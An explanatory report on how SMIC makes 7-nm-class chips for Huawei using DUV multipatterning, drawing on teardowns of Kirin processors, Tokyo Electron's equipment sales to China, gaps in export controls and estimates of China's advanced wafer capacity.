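# SMIC's 7-nanometre process, Tokyo Electron's tools and China's AI chip capacity

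## How 7-nanometre-class chips are made without extreme ultraviolet light

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) is China's largest contract chipmaker, meaning it manufactures chips that other firms design. Since 2022 it has sold 7-nanometre-class chips, a generation that its Taiwanese rival TSMC brought to market in 2018. SMIC makes them without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing technology that TSMC, Samsung and Intel use for their most advanced chips. Its main customer is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, whose design arm HiSilicon develops the Kirin processors in Huawei's phones and the Ascend accelerators in its AI servers. China's capacity to produce its own AI computing power therefore depends heavily on how well this process works and how many wafers SMIC can put through it.

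Most of the machines in a chip factory, or fab, do jobs other than printing circuit patterns. Tokyo Electron (TEL), a Japanese company, makes many of the machines that coat wafers, deposit and etch material, and clean the wafers. Its annual securities report, *有価証券報告書* (2025), gives sales of ¥2.43 trillion for the year to March 2025 and more than 96,000 machines shipped to date.

SMIC has no EUV machines because only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, a 2026 paper by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute. An EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and costs between $150 million and $400 million. SMIC instead uses an older type of machine, the deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion scanner,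 which shines 193 nm light through a film of water between the lens and the wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are made.

### What a node name means

Decades ago, a name such as "7 nm" gave the rough size of a real part of the transistor, but it now labels a generation of manufacturing. Afzal Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open a phone chip for *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, a teardown for the research firm SemiAnalysis. TSMC had made the chip on N6, a refinement of its 7 nm process, N7. The pitch, or distance at which a feature repeats, was 57 nm for the transistor gates and about 40 nm for the finest wires.

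Density is a better measure. Ahmad and Wagner use the Bohr metric, which estimates how many transistors fit in a square millimetre from two common building blocks of a logic circuit, with a small gate weighted 60% and a larger storage cell 40%. The estimate is 107.7 million for N6 and slightly higher for SMIC's newest process. "7-nm-class" describes processes with roughly the density of N7. A single dimension can be very misleading. For example, one layer of wires in that same SMIC process has a tighter pitch than the equivalent layer in Intel's much more advanced 18A chips. Ahmad and Wagner put this comparison in their headline, then describe it as cherry-picked.

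### The limit of a single exposure

A standard formula gives the finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is the width of one line when lines and gaps are equal. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. The water in an immersion scanner raises it to 1.35, compared with less than 1 in air. The factor k1 covers everything else engineers can improve, such as the shape of the light source, the design of the mask (the plate that carries the pattern) and the chemistry of the light-sensitive coating. For a single exposure of repeating lines, k1 cannot fall below 0.25, and about 0.28 is difficult but workable.

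For DUV immersion, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40 nm, so the pitch is about 80 nm. Even at the theoretical minimum k1 of 0.25, the pitch would be about 71 nm. An EUV scanner with a numerical aperture of 0.33 would reach a pitch of about 23 nm at a k1 of 0.28. Fabs run EUV at a higher k1 because it is easier to manufacture with. This makes the pitch larger, but a single exposure can still print the 40 nm wire pitch of a 7-nm-class chip.

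With DUV, a fab has to build those wires from a coarser pattern. The obvious way is to print and etch every second line, then print and etch the rest in the gaps, which is called litho-etch-litho-etch (LELE). However, the two sets of lines can be misaligned. If the lines and gaps are meant to be 20 nm wide, a second mask that lands 3 nm off target leaves gaps of 17 nm on one side of each line and 23 nm on the other. In self-aligned double patterning (SADP), by contrast, a film grown on the first set of lines fixes the position of the second set (Siemens, 2016).

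### Double patterning, step by step

The fab first cleans the wafer and deposits several thin films on it. A coater/developer, or "track", then spins on a liquid photoresist and bakes it. The scanner projects the mask's pattern on to the resist, and the wafer returns to the track, which washes away the unwanted resist and bakes what remains. TEL does not make scanners, but the track is its strongest product. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Coater/developer* dates TEL's Clean Track to 1988, when the company replaced the conveyor belts of earlier machines with a robot arm. SemiAnalysis, in a general account of lithography, assumes that the track is a TEL machine. TEL's product text, listed in the trade directory Environmental Expert under *Tokyo Electron Limited (TEL) products*, describes the later LITHIUS Pro Z as a track for "the 10nm technology node and beyond".

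Next, an etcher uses plasma to carve the resist pattern into the film below, leaving a row of temporary lines, or mandrels. The etch can also narrow the mandrels. For a final pitch of 40 nm, the fab aims for mandrels 20 nm wide, one every 80 nm. Some versions skip this etch and use the resist lines themselves as mandrels, as Liao's *SADP (Self-Aligned Double Patterning)* (2018) describes. TEL also makes etchers, including the Episode UL platform, which holds 4 to 12 processing chambers, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *TEL Introduces Episode UL as the Next Generation Etch Platform*.

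To divide the pitch, a deposition machine first covers the tops and sides of the mandrels and the floor between them with an even film, 20 nm thick in this example. Fabs use atomic layer deposition (ALD) for this because it controls the thickness closely, building up the film one very thin layer at a time. TEL sells furnaces that can do ALD. Energy XPRT's *Telindy Plus*, another directory entry, describes a thermal processing system that TEL has extended to ALD. TEL also makes deposition machines that process one wafer at a time, and Tokyo Electron (2024) announced a new family of them with up to eight process modules on one platform.

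TEL has strong rivals in deposition. In batch ALD, where one machine treats many wafers together, SemiAnalysis credits the Japanese company Kokusai Electric with about 70 percent of the market and TEL with most of the rest. The Dutch company ASM sells a competing machine, and ASM's *XP8® DCM™ PEALD* lists low-temperature spacers for multiple patterning among the machine's uses.

A second etch, directed straight down, removes the film from the tops of the mandrels and from the floor. This leaves the film on the mandrels' sides as thin upright walls, called spacers. A third etch uses a chemistry that removes the mandrels but not the spacers. Two spacers remain for each mandrel, so the method produces two shapes for every one on the mask, according to David Abercrombie of Mentor Graphics. In the example, the spacers are 20 nm thick and 20 nm apart, giving a pitch of 40 nm.

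A fourth etch transfers the spacer pattern into the layer beneath, and the wafer goes to a cleaning machine. Cleaning is repeated throughout the sequence because residue from one step becomes a defect in the next. At these sizes, drying can also cause damage, because the surface tension of liquid between tall, thin lines can pull them over. Silicon Semiconductor's *TEL Announces Single Wafer Cleaning System* describes a version of TEL's CELLESTA cleaner that avoids this with a supercritical drying chamber, where the fluid leaves without forming a liquid surface.

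This leaves long parallel lines, joined at the ends where the film wrapped around each mandrel. A working circuit needs breaks in these lines, so the fab prints a second mask, called the cut or block mask, to trim line ends and remove surplus lines. This step sends the wafer through the track, the scanner and an etcher again. The masks do not look much like the finished circuit. In an example from Siemens (2015), the designer makes two short neighbouring wires by lengthening one of them on the first mask and adding a line that was not in the layout.

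TEL thus makes every main type of machine in the sequence except the scanner. In a September 2024 interview with KED Global, the company said it was the only one with equipment for all four surrounding processes: deposition, coating and developing, etching and cleaning. A fab can still assemble the same sequence from several suppliers, because TEL is not the only source at each step. It has competitors in ALD, for example.

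### Quadruple patterning

Self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP) runs the spacer sequence twice. The first spacers serve as mandrels for a second film, and another round of etching leaves two new spacers for each old one. This produces four lines for each one the scanner printed, reducing an 80 nm pitch to 20 nm. For these dimensions, a fab would etch the first mandrels to a width of 30 nm and then grow two successive sets of spacers, each 10 nm thick.

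GlobalSino's *Integrated Circuits and Materials*, an online handbook, describes two ways to form the second set of spacers. A fab can etch the first spacer pattern into another layer of mandrel material and form the second spacers on that, which allows it to use silicon dioxide for both sets. Or it can deposit the second spacers directly on the first, which avoids a transfer step but requires two materials that etch differently, such as silicon dioxide and titanium dioxide. TEL develops process recipes as well as machines. Semiconductor Digest reported that Sophie Thibaut of TEL presented a resist-level spacer-on-spacer process for pitches below 32 nm at a conference.

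No 7-nm-class chip needs a 20 nm pitch. Ahmad and Wagner put the limit of double patterning at a 40 nm pitch. For anything tighter, chipmakers use self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), which lets them print well within the scanner's limit. For example, Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC prints the fins of its newest transistors at a 128 nm pitch, which SAQP divides by four to reach 32 nm.

### Why the method costs money and yield

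The step counts below are for one layer of plain lines, before any cuts, and assume the two-mandrel version of SAQP.

| Method | Finest pitch with DUV immersion | Exposures | Spacer depositions | Etches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 80 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| LELE | 40 nm | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| SADP | 40 nm | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| SAQP | 20 nm | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In both SADP and SAQP, the scanner prints the lines only once. Deposition and etching then divide the pitch, so a fab without EUV needs many more deposition and etching machines, and more cleaning between steps, to produce the same number of wafers.

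The scanner's extra work comes mainly from the cuts. Where cuts lie closer together than one exposure can resolve, the fab must split them across several masks. Slides by Robert Clark of TEL show three more rounds of lithography and etching to cut a set of SAQP lines, bringing that layer to four masks. Fedasiuk and Torres count more than 80 lithography steps in a modern 7 nm logic chip and estimate that about a dozen critical layers need doubling or quadrupling. From this, they estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. This rough figure leaves out the added load on etch and deposition, which the table suggests is heavier than the added load on the scanner.

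Each added mask must also align with the others, and chipmakers call any misalignment overlay error. Overlay error and variation in line width together produce edge placement error, the distance between a feature's edge and where the designer wanted it, which is what matters to the circuit. Leusink (2017), in slides for a workshop on deposition, traces the combined error to the mandrels, the spacers and the cuts, and lists rough line edges, leaning lines and clogged etching among the causes.

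Self-alignment removes one source of this error but creates another. If the mandrels in the SADP example are 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, they leave 22 nm spaces that alternate with 18 nm spaces across the whole chip. The cut mask still depends on ordinary alignment. At a 40 nm pitch, the edge of a cut should fall in the middle of a 20 nm gap. If the combined errors exceed 10 nm, the cut leaves part of its target in place or removes part of the neighbouring line. At a 20 nm pitch, the limit is 5 nm.

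Defects also accumulate with each added step. If a fab adds 100 steps and each spoils one die (one chip's worth of silicon) in a thousand, it loses nearly a tenth of its output to those steps. The wafer also spends longer in the fab, which ties up machines and makes engineers wait longer to learn whether a process change has worked. The size of the penalty for SMIC is much harder to establish. Fedasiuk and Torres cite an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent, but that process needs more multipatterning than the 7-nm-class chips do.

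### TSMC did it first

TSMC and Intel both made 7 nm products with DUV immersion alone before SMIC did, as the chip analyst Dick James points out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*. He notes that such chips do not require EUV, although many people believe they do, but he expects longer cycle times and probably lower yields without it. He also thinks multipatterning could take SMIC to 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm if China is willing to bear the cost.

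TSMC introduced EUV with a later version of the process, N7+. Its only customer for that version was Huawei, which lost access to TSMC in 2020. TSMC could use EUV for its most difficult layers as it moved to finer nodes, but SMIC has to achieve each further shrink with the same deep-ultraviolet scanners. Ahmad and Wagner expect SMIC's next shrink to require quadruple instead of double patterning for at least one more layer of wiring.

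## What teardowns of Huawei's Kirin phone processors show

SMIC discloses little about its most advanced manufacturing. When Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023, SMIC had never confirmed making 7-nm-class chips, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*. Most public knowledge of its 7-nm process therefore comes from teardowns, in which a laboratory buys a product, removes the chip, cuts through it and measures the structures inside.

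### The bitcoin-mining chip

In July 2022, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for paying clients, found the first 7-nm-class chip from SMIC in a bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa. SemiAnalysis' *China's SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* reported that the die measured only 19.3 mm² and that MinerVa dated the start of production to July 2021. SMIC made the chip on N+1, its first process in this class.

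Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that N+1's gate and wire pitches matched those of TSMC's older 10 nm process, and that its fins were even further apart. SMIC made up for this with a more compact layout. It made its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic, only six wire pitches tall, compared with 8.25 in TSMC's 10 nm process, and halved the gap between neighbouring cells. This gave N+1 a density of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, close to that of TSMC's first 7 nm process. Jones accepted N+1 as 7-nm-class but took its wide gate pitch as a sign that SMIC was still struggling to make small transistors perform well.

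The miner was weak evidence that SMIC could make other advanced chips. Mining chips are simpler to manufacture than phone processors because they do not need dense static memory (SRAM), according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* reported that they also tolerate more variation between transistors. MinerVa also needed few chips. At the time, Abt wrote in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*, for TechInsights, that he expected SMIC's production capability to be "very limited".

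### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 without saying who had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S. The state-controlled *Global Times* reported a rumour that SMIC had used a 5-nm-class process. TechInsights identified SMIC as the manufacturer from features on the die, then measured the pitches of the gates, fins and lowest wires. These were smaller than in SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than in 5 nm chips. TechInsights concluded that the chip came from a second-generation 7 nm process, N+2.

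The die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the 105 mm² of the earlier Kirin 9000. TSMC made the Kirin 9000 on N5, a 5 nm process denser than SMIC's, so Huawei had to fit its newer design into a similar area with larger transistors. The N+2 chips had two cores for neural-network calculations instead of the Kirin 9000's three, probably to save space, according to Ahmad and Wagner.

The Kirin 9000S changed minds about SMIC's process because it was a complete phone processor with a built-in 5G modem. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* describes N+2 as the most advanced Chinese process without EUV that the firm had found to support all the elements of such a chip, including embedded SRAM. The Kirin die was also more than five times the size of the miner's, at 107 mm² compared with 19.3 mm². If defects fall at random, a defect rate that spoils about 12% of dies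 of the smaller size will spoil half of those of the larger size.

The phone was also a mass-market product, so SMIC had to produce its chips in volume, not just demonstrate them in a laboratory. CSIS cited projections that Huawei would sell about 40 million phones in 2023, half of them with the new chips, and 60 million in 2024, most or all with SMIC-made processors.

People drew opposite conclusions about US policy from the chip. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing". US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls were working because the chip was years behind American ones (Manners, 2024, *Huawei Mate 60 Pro processor made on SMIC 7nm N+2 process*). The teardown partly supports both views, because SMIC made the chip, but did so about five years after TSMC reached the same generation.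 It is a poor test of the broad controls the United States introduced in October 2022 because, according to CSIS, SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020.

### Whether SMIC copied TSMC

heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* describes N+2 as reportedly a close copy of TSMC's N7. TechInsights made a similar claim about N+1 in 2022. Its product brief, which SemiAnalysis quoted, said initial images of the mining chip suggested "a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". A follow-up, TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, reported "many similarities" and offered the details to subscribers.

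Jones disagreed about N+1, because its pitches were looser than those of TSMC's first 7 nm process and some of its layout techniques were more advanced. N+2 is not an exact copy either. Ahmad and Wagner compared SMIC's processes with TSMC's N6, which kept N7's pitches largely unchanged. N+2 has a wider gate pitch than N6 and fits three wires of its second metal layer over every two gates, while N6 has one wire per gate. SMIC may still have learned a great deal from TSMC, whose engineers it has hired, but measurements of a finished chip cannot show where its manufacturing process came from.

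### From N+2 to N+3

Huawei stayed on N+2 for about two years. TechInsights found it in the Kirin 9010 of the Pura 70 Ultra phone and in the Kirin 9020 of the Mate 70 Pro+, which was rumoured to have a 5 nm chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 70 Pro+* describes the 9020 as having a new floorplan but the same minimum feature sizes. Sohail of the news site Wccftech reported that its die was 15% larger than the 9010's, so Huawei was gaining performance partly by using more silicon. In June 2025 TechInsights also found N+2 in the Kirin X90 laptop chip. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) concluded that SMIC probably could not yet make a 5 nm equivalent at scale.

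At that point TechInsights still used "N+3" to mean SMIC's awaited 5 nm process. N+3 arrived that autumn in the Kirin 9030 of the Mate 80 series, but TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed the process as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than the commercial 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

The fullest public measurements come from Ahmad and Wagner (June 2026). The table's N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they report. M0, M1 and M2 are the three lowest wiring layers.

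| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Cell height | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| M0 pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm |
| M1 pitch | 42 nm | 38 nm | 57 nm |
| M2 pitch | 42 nm | 40 nm | about 40 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 (implied) | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A standard cell has a fixed height and a width that is a whole number of gate pitches, so reducing either the height or the gate pitch shrinks its area. One gate pitch of an N+2 cell covers 63 × 252 = 15,876 nm², and one of an N+3 cell covers 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm², about 18% less. If the cells are otherwise alike, N+3 fits 22% more transistors in the same area. The N+2 density in the table follows from this ratio.

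Parts of the actual chip shrank by similar amounts. The middle-sized processor core, whose design hardly changed, became about 22% smaller, and the memory arrays in the largest cache shrank by 18%. Some of the memory reduction made up for N+2's memory cells being unusually large for a 7-nm-class process. Huawei used the space saved for a fourth middle core, two more graphics units and larger caches, so the die stayed at about 140 mm².

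SMIC's N+3 and TSMC's N6 have the same gate pitch, so N+3's 5% higher density comes from its shorter cells. SMIC saves height by placing the electrical contact to each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, rather than to one side as TSMC does in N6.

SMIC appears to need SAQP for the M0 wires as well as the fins, because both have pitches well below 40 nm. The M0 wires also vary in width between 21.5 and 24 nm in a repeating pattern, which is what small errors in the mandrels and spacers would produce. M1 and M2 appear to be made with double patterning, although M1 is close to the limit. To reach a 38 nm pitch this way, the scanner must first print lines at a 76 nm pitch, which requires a k1 of about 0.27, just above the theoretical minimum. The N6 wires that Ahmad and Wagner examined need only double patterning.

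### Performance per watt

The Kirin 9030 trails its rivals by much more in energy efficiency than in density. According to Ahmad and Wagner, Apple's current low-power core does 20% more integer work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 W, compared with 4.5 W for Huawei's. That is more than five times as much work per unit of energy. Even the fast core in Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster than Huawei's at about the same power. The Kirin 9030 Pro is 70 to 79% faster than the 9020 in two standard graphics tests, but current Qualcomm and MediaTek chips are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast as the 9030 Pro.

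SMIC's process is only partly responsible for the performance gap. Apple and Qualcomm use newer TSMC processes whose transistors run faster at a given voltage, but Huawei's core designs are also several years old by industry standards. The M1 core does 35% more work per clock cycle than Huawei's, and its clock speed is about 16% higher. Work per cycle depends mainly on the design, although a better process also gives designers more transistors. The teardown cannot fully separate the effects of process and design because nobody has made the same core on both N+3 and N6.

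Ahmad and Wagner did find one limitation in the process as Huawei used it. The Kirin 9030 contained only one type of logic cell, with two fins per transistor. TSMC also offers N6 customers a larger three-fin cell that drives more current, which designers use for fast circuits.

### How much further SMIC could go

Ahmad and Wagner sketch two further nodes made without EUV. One, a hypothetical N+4, would have a cell height of 198 nm and a gate pitch of 54 nm, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. By this measure, N+3 is about 18% less dense than commercial 5 nm, which fits TechInsights' judgement.

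To reach N+4, SMIC would have to remove one of the five M0 wires that cross each cell and move the two types of transistor closer together. The M2 pitch would fall to about 35 nm, which would require SAQP. M1 would probably need it too, unless SMIC accepted fewer wires in that layer. Each change is plausible, but together they would make the move to N+4 harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer, cost more and leave less room for error.

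For N+5, SMIC would move the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which would free enough space to cut the cell height to 170 nm. The estimated density is 163.6 million, similar to the high-performance version of Intel's 18A. SMIC would first have to learn to thin wafers and align patterns on both faces, and Ahmad and Wagner think the result would be much more expensive than a leading-edge process of the same density. Both density estimates match the result of scaling N+3's density by cell footprint, so they depend on SMIC wiring the smaller cells as effectively as it does now.

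Huawei turned to stacking with the Kirin 9050 Pro, launched in September 2026, which bonds two dies face to face, with most of the computing circuits on one and the caches on the other. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, SMIC made the first die on N+3 and the second on N+2, but neither company has confirmed this. Huawei reports that density rose from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre and that the fast processor cores use 41% less power for the same performance, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026).

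Those densities are not comparable with the ones in the table because Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Each die measures about 121 mm², so a processor now needs about 241 mm² of SMIC's 7-nm-class silicon, 70% more than the Kirin 9030. Stacking improves the phone without a finer process, but SMIC gets fewer processors from each wafer.

### Yield, cost and volume

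A teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but Abt notes that it cannot identify the machines that made them. Analysts can still infer a good deal about how the chip was made. For example, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of lithography masks, which helps analysts estimate how much processing each wafer needs, but not how often that processing fails.

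Teardowns can't show yield because faulty dies never reach the shops. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 600 dies the size of the Kirin 9000S. To supply 20 million phones, SMIC would need about 42,000 wafers if 80% of the dies worked, or 111,000 if only 30% did, but the phones would be identical in both cases. Calculating the yield would require knowing how many wafers SMIC had used, as well as accurate sales figures.

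Claims about SMIC's yields and costs therefore rest on other evidence. In an analysis of Huawei's production, SemiAnalysis called yields on the 7-nm-class processes poor, and heise online reports that N+3 is considered expensive and probably depends on subsidies. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepts that SMIC can make production-quality phone chips on N+3 but expects low yields for data-centre AI chips. It bases this forecast on how new the process is and on the limits of DUV lithography, not on a count of working dies.

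## Tokyo Electron and the equipping of China's advanced fabs

There is no public list of the machines on SMIC's 7-nm-class lines. Sales data show that TEL supplies SMIC, and the process requires the kinds of machine TEL makes. TEL's tools are therefore very likely in use on these lines, but this is an inference.

The best evidence of sales comes from findings published in 2025 by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee used data supplied by the five largest toolmakers: TEL, ASML and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. SMIC's Beijing company was among each toolmaker's 30 largest Chinese customers between 2022 and 2024. Four of the five also sold large amounts to other SMIC companies. These included SMIC South, which runs 7 nm lines, but the committee does not say which toolmakers supplied SMIC South.

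The data show a closer link between TEL and another advanced fab, Pengxinwei (PXW), a Shenzhen company that concentrates on advanced logic chips. The committee places PXW in a network of fabs working for Huawei. PXW was among the top 30 Chinese customers of TEL and ASML, but not of any of the American companies. The committee also states that fabs in this network have used American, Dutch and Japanese tools to build Huawei's chips, but it does not name the machines.

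The inference that SMIC uses Tokyo Electron's tools is safest for the coater/developer track, the company's strongest product. It is weaker for etching and deposition tools, because SMIC can choose among several foreign and Chinese suppliers.

### TEL's sales to China

By the committee's count, China provided 44% of TEL's sales in 2024. The committee mostly uses financial years, and its figures match TEL's year to March 2024. TEL sold $1.23 billion of equipment to companies already on a US restricted list. This was 21.3% of its Chinese revenue, which implies a total of about $5.8 billion. Another 30% came from companies that the United States had listed by February 2025, and almost half from companies on no list.

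Only part of this money can have paid for advanced logic lines. The committee does not break down sales by type of chip, but several of TEL's main Chinese customers make memory, including YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, and a sister company of CXMT, the country's leading DRAM maker. SMIC also makes many older kinds of chip. Chinese companies accounted for 39% of the five toolmakers' sales in 2024 but have only a low single-digit share of the world market for advanced logic chips, so most of the equipment must have gone to other kinds of production.

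The five companies' Chinese revenue rose 66% between 2022 and 2024, to $38 billion. Some of them told the committee that they shipped delayed orders to China because customers elsewhere had cut spending in 2023. SemiAnalysis also points to stockpiling. When the United States announces new controls, Japan and the Netherlands often follow about six months later or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to order years' worth of equipment.

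TEL's dependence on China has since fallen. In late 2024 it expected China's share of sales to drop to 30% the next year, according to Alpha Spread's *Strong AI Demand Drives Growth at Tokyo Electron*. A transcript from Stock Alarm shows the share was above 40% until the January–March 2025 quarter, when Korea and Taiwan both took larger shares. China's share of an equipment maker's sales can swing sharply. At Lam, it was 43% in the September 2025 quarter, 26% in June 2026 and 35% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue as Share Rebounds* (2026).

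### How the rules let tools through

The United States put SMIC on its Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it US technology. Officials would normally refuse licences only for equipment "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge other applications case by case. Very little multipatterning equipment is unique to those chips, because fabs also use similar etchers, deposition machines and cleaners at 28 nm.

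The committee obtained licensing records from two unnamed toolmakers. Between January 2021 and December 2024, one of them made 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. Officials approved 110, refused 22 and returned 32 without a decision, and 32 were still pending. The other made 66 applications over a similar period, of which officials approved 39 and refused five. The records do not identify the tools, and the committee thinks they were very probably not advanced. However, a tool for older chips can still be useful on a 7-nm-class line.

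In October 2022 the United States introduced broader controls, which it expanded a year later. They restrict sales of certain tools to all of China, and supplies to any Chinese fab that makes logic chips at 16/14 nm or below. They also stop Americans from servicing such a fab's machines without a licence. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. Japanese rules cover most of TEL's exports, although US rules apply to some of them.

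| Restriction on | What it stops | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | Unlicensed sales of that machine anywhere in China | Leaves out most machines that fabs also need for older chips |
| A buyer | Unlicensed sales to a named company | Another company can buy the machine |
| A use | Unlicensed supplies to fabs making advanced chips | The buyer can misstate the use or move the machine later |

Japan and the Netherlands have largely matched the US restrictions on tools. Their restrictions on buyers and uses are narrower than the American ones, and neither country has matched the US limits on servicing. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to more foreign-made tools, but exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands.

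Sales reflect this difference. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American companies' sales to Chinese firms already on a restricted list fell by 56%, to $786 million. TEL's and ASML's combined sales to such firms more than tripled, and ASML's alone reached $2.98 billion.

The contrast nearly disappears if the count includes companies that the United States listed later. Lam and KLA together earned 20% of their 2024 revenue from companies that were on a list by February 2025, compared with 19% for TEL and ASML. American toolmakers were therefore selling heavily to many of the same kinds of customer before the government listed them.

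### The alleged workarounds

SiEn (based in Qingdao) and Shenzhen Pensun (also known as Pengxinxu or PST) were among the top Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. The committee alleges that both belong to Huawei's hidden network. Until the United States listed them in December 2024, they could buy many tools that listed companies could not.

Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, used satellite images to show a new Pensun fab next to SMIC. They found a similar arrangement at PXW, where Pengjin, an unlisted company, was building a cleanroom across the street. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, more than half of it with American companies. That would have made Huawei, which had bought almost nothing in 2022, the world's fourth-largest buyer.

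Patel and colleagues also reported that an automated overhead track connects two SMIC buildings. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced logic chips. The other officially makes only older chips, so it can import tools that the first cannot. A wafer from the advanced line could cross to the other building for a single etching or deposition step on one of those tools, then return.

The track makes this easy, but Patel and colleagues give no record of wafers crossing for that purpose. A fab's location next to SMIC also does not prove that it passes machines to SMIC. Patel and colleagues nevertheless call the violations "egregious". The Select Committee is more careful. It did not investigate whether the toolmakers had complied with the law, and it does not accuse any of them of breaking it.

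Between 2023 and 2024, Lam's sales to Chinese companies already on a restricted list fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies added by February 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee suspects the newer customers took over the older ones' work. TEL's sales shifted in the same way but by much less.

Chinese buyers also switched to an older scanner, ASML's NXT:1980i, after the Dutch government restricted the company's three best immersion models in late 2023. Chinese orders for two of the restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, fell to zero in 2024, while orders for the NXT:1980i nearly tripled. Buyers said they wanted it for older chips, but it can also make 7-nm-class chips. SemiAnalysis reports that the rules allow the scanner even at certain SMIC sites.

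According to Patel and colleagues, the US controls of 2022 covered CXMT's advanced DRAM process, but the 2023 rules introduced a new method of calculating its dimensions that put it just outside the limit. CXMT also renamed the process from 17 nm or 18.5 nm to 19 nm without changing the process itself.

### How many advanced wafers China can make

SMIC does not publish its capacity for 7-nm-class chips. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC would be able to start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these estimates conservative. They are for wafer starts, so actual output also depends on how fully SMIC uses the lines and how many dies work.

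The Select Committee gives no competing figure, but it found that China's capacity for advanced logic had grown only to a limited extent since 2020 and remained a small share of the world total. It counts processes of 16/14 nm and below as advanced, a broader range than SemiAnalysis's estimate covers. The committee attributes the slow growth to export controls, while SemiAnalysis emphasises how much equipment SMIC has stockpiled.

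A rough calculation suggests that China has imported enough scanners for the growth SemiAnalysis forecasts. If each 7-nm-class wafer passes through an immersion scanner 40 times, and one scanner handles 100,000 passes a month (about 140 an hour), each scanner could support 2,500 wafers a month. SMIC would need 18 scanners for 45,000 wafers a month and 32 for 80,000.

ASML sold 418 lithography systems in 2024, and the committee calculates that about 247 of them (59%) went to China. Many of these were not immersion scanners, but China bought 70% of the immersion scanners ASML sold that year. Even if SMIC needed three times as many scanners as in the example, the main question would be whether it could use enough of them on its advanced lines. SMIC would also need matching tracks, etchers and deposition machines, and TEL matters most as a supplier of these.

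SMIC may not remain the only large producer. Hua Hong, another Chinese contract chipmaker, has also started work at 7 nm. SemiAnalysis cites reports that Huawei's own fabs could together produce more than SMIC in 2026, and notes that export controls do not cover all of those fabs. If so, estimates for SMIC alone would understate China's total. However, SemiAnalysis made its forecast before the United States halted some tool shipments in April 2026.

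### The case for controlling the whole country

The Select Committee wants the United States and its allies to restrict sales to all of China. Its proposal covers important components and every tool that can process 300 mm wafers, the size all advanced fabs use. It would also restrict servicing. If Japan and the Netherlands refused, the United States would claim authority over their tools because nearly all those tools contain chips made with US technology.

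The case for a country-wide ban rests on these workarounds. If a banned fab can get tools through a neighbouring fab, sellers cannot control where the tools end up. A ban on the whole country would stop the neighbour from buying them legally. Patel and colleagues likewise argue that governments should treat all Chinese fabs as interchangeable. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also favours country-wide controls and limits on servicing, as do Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute.

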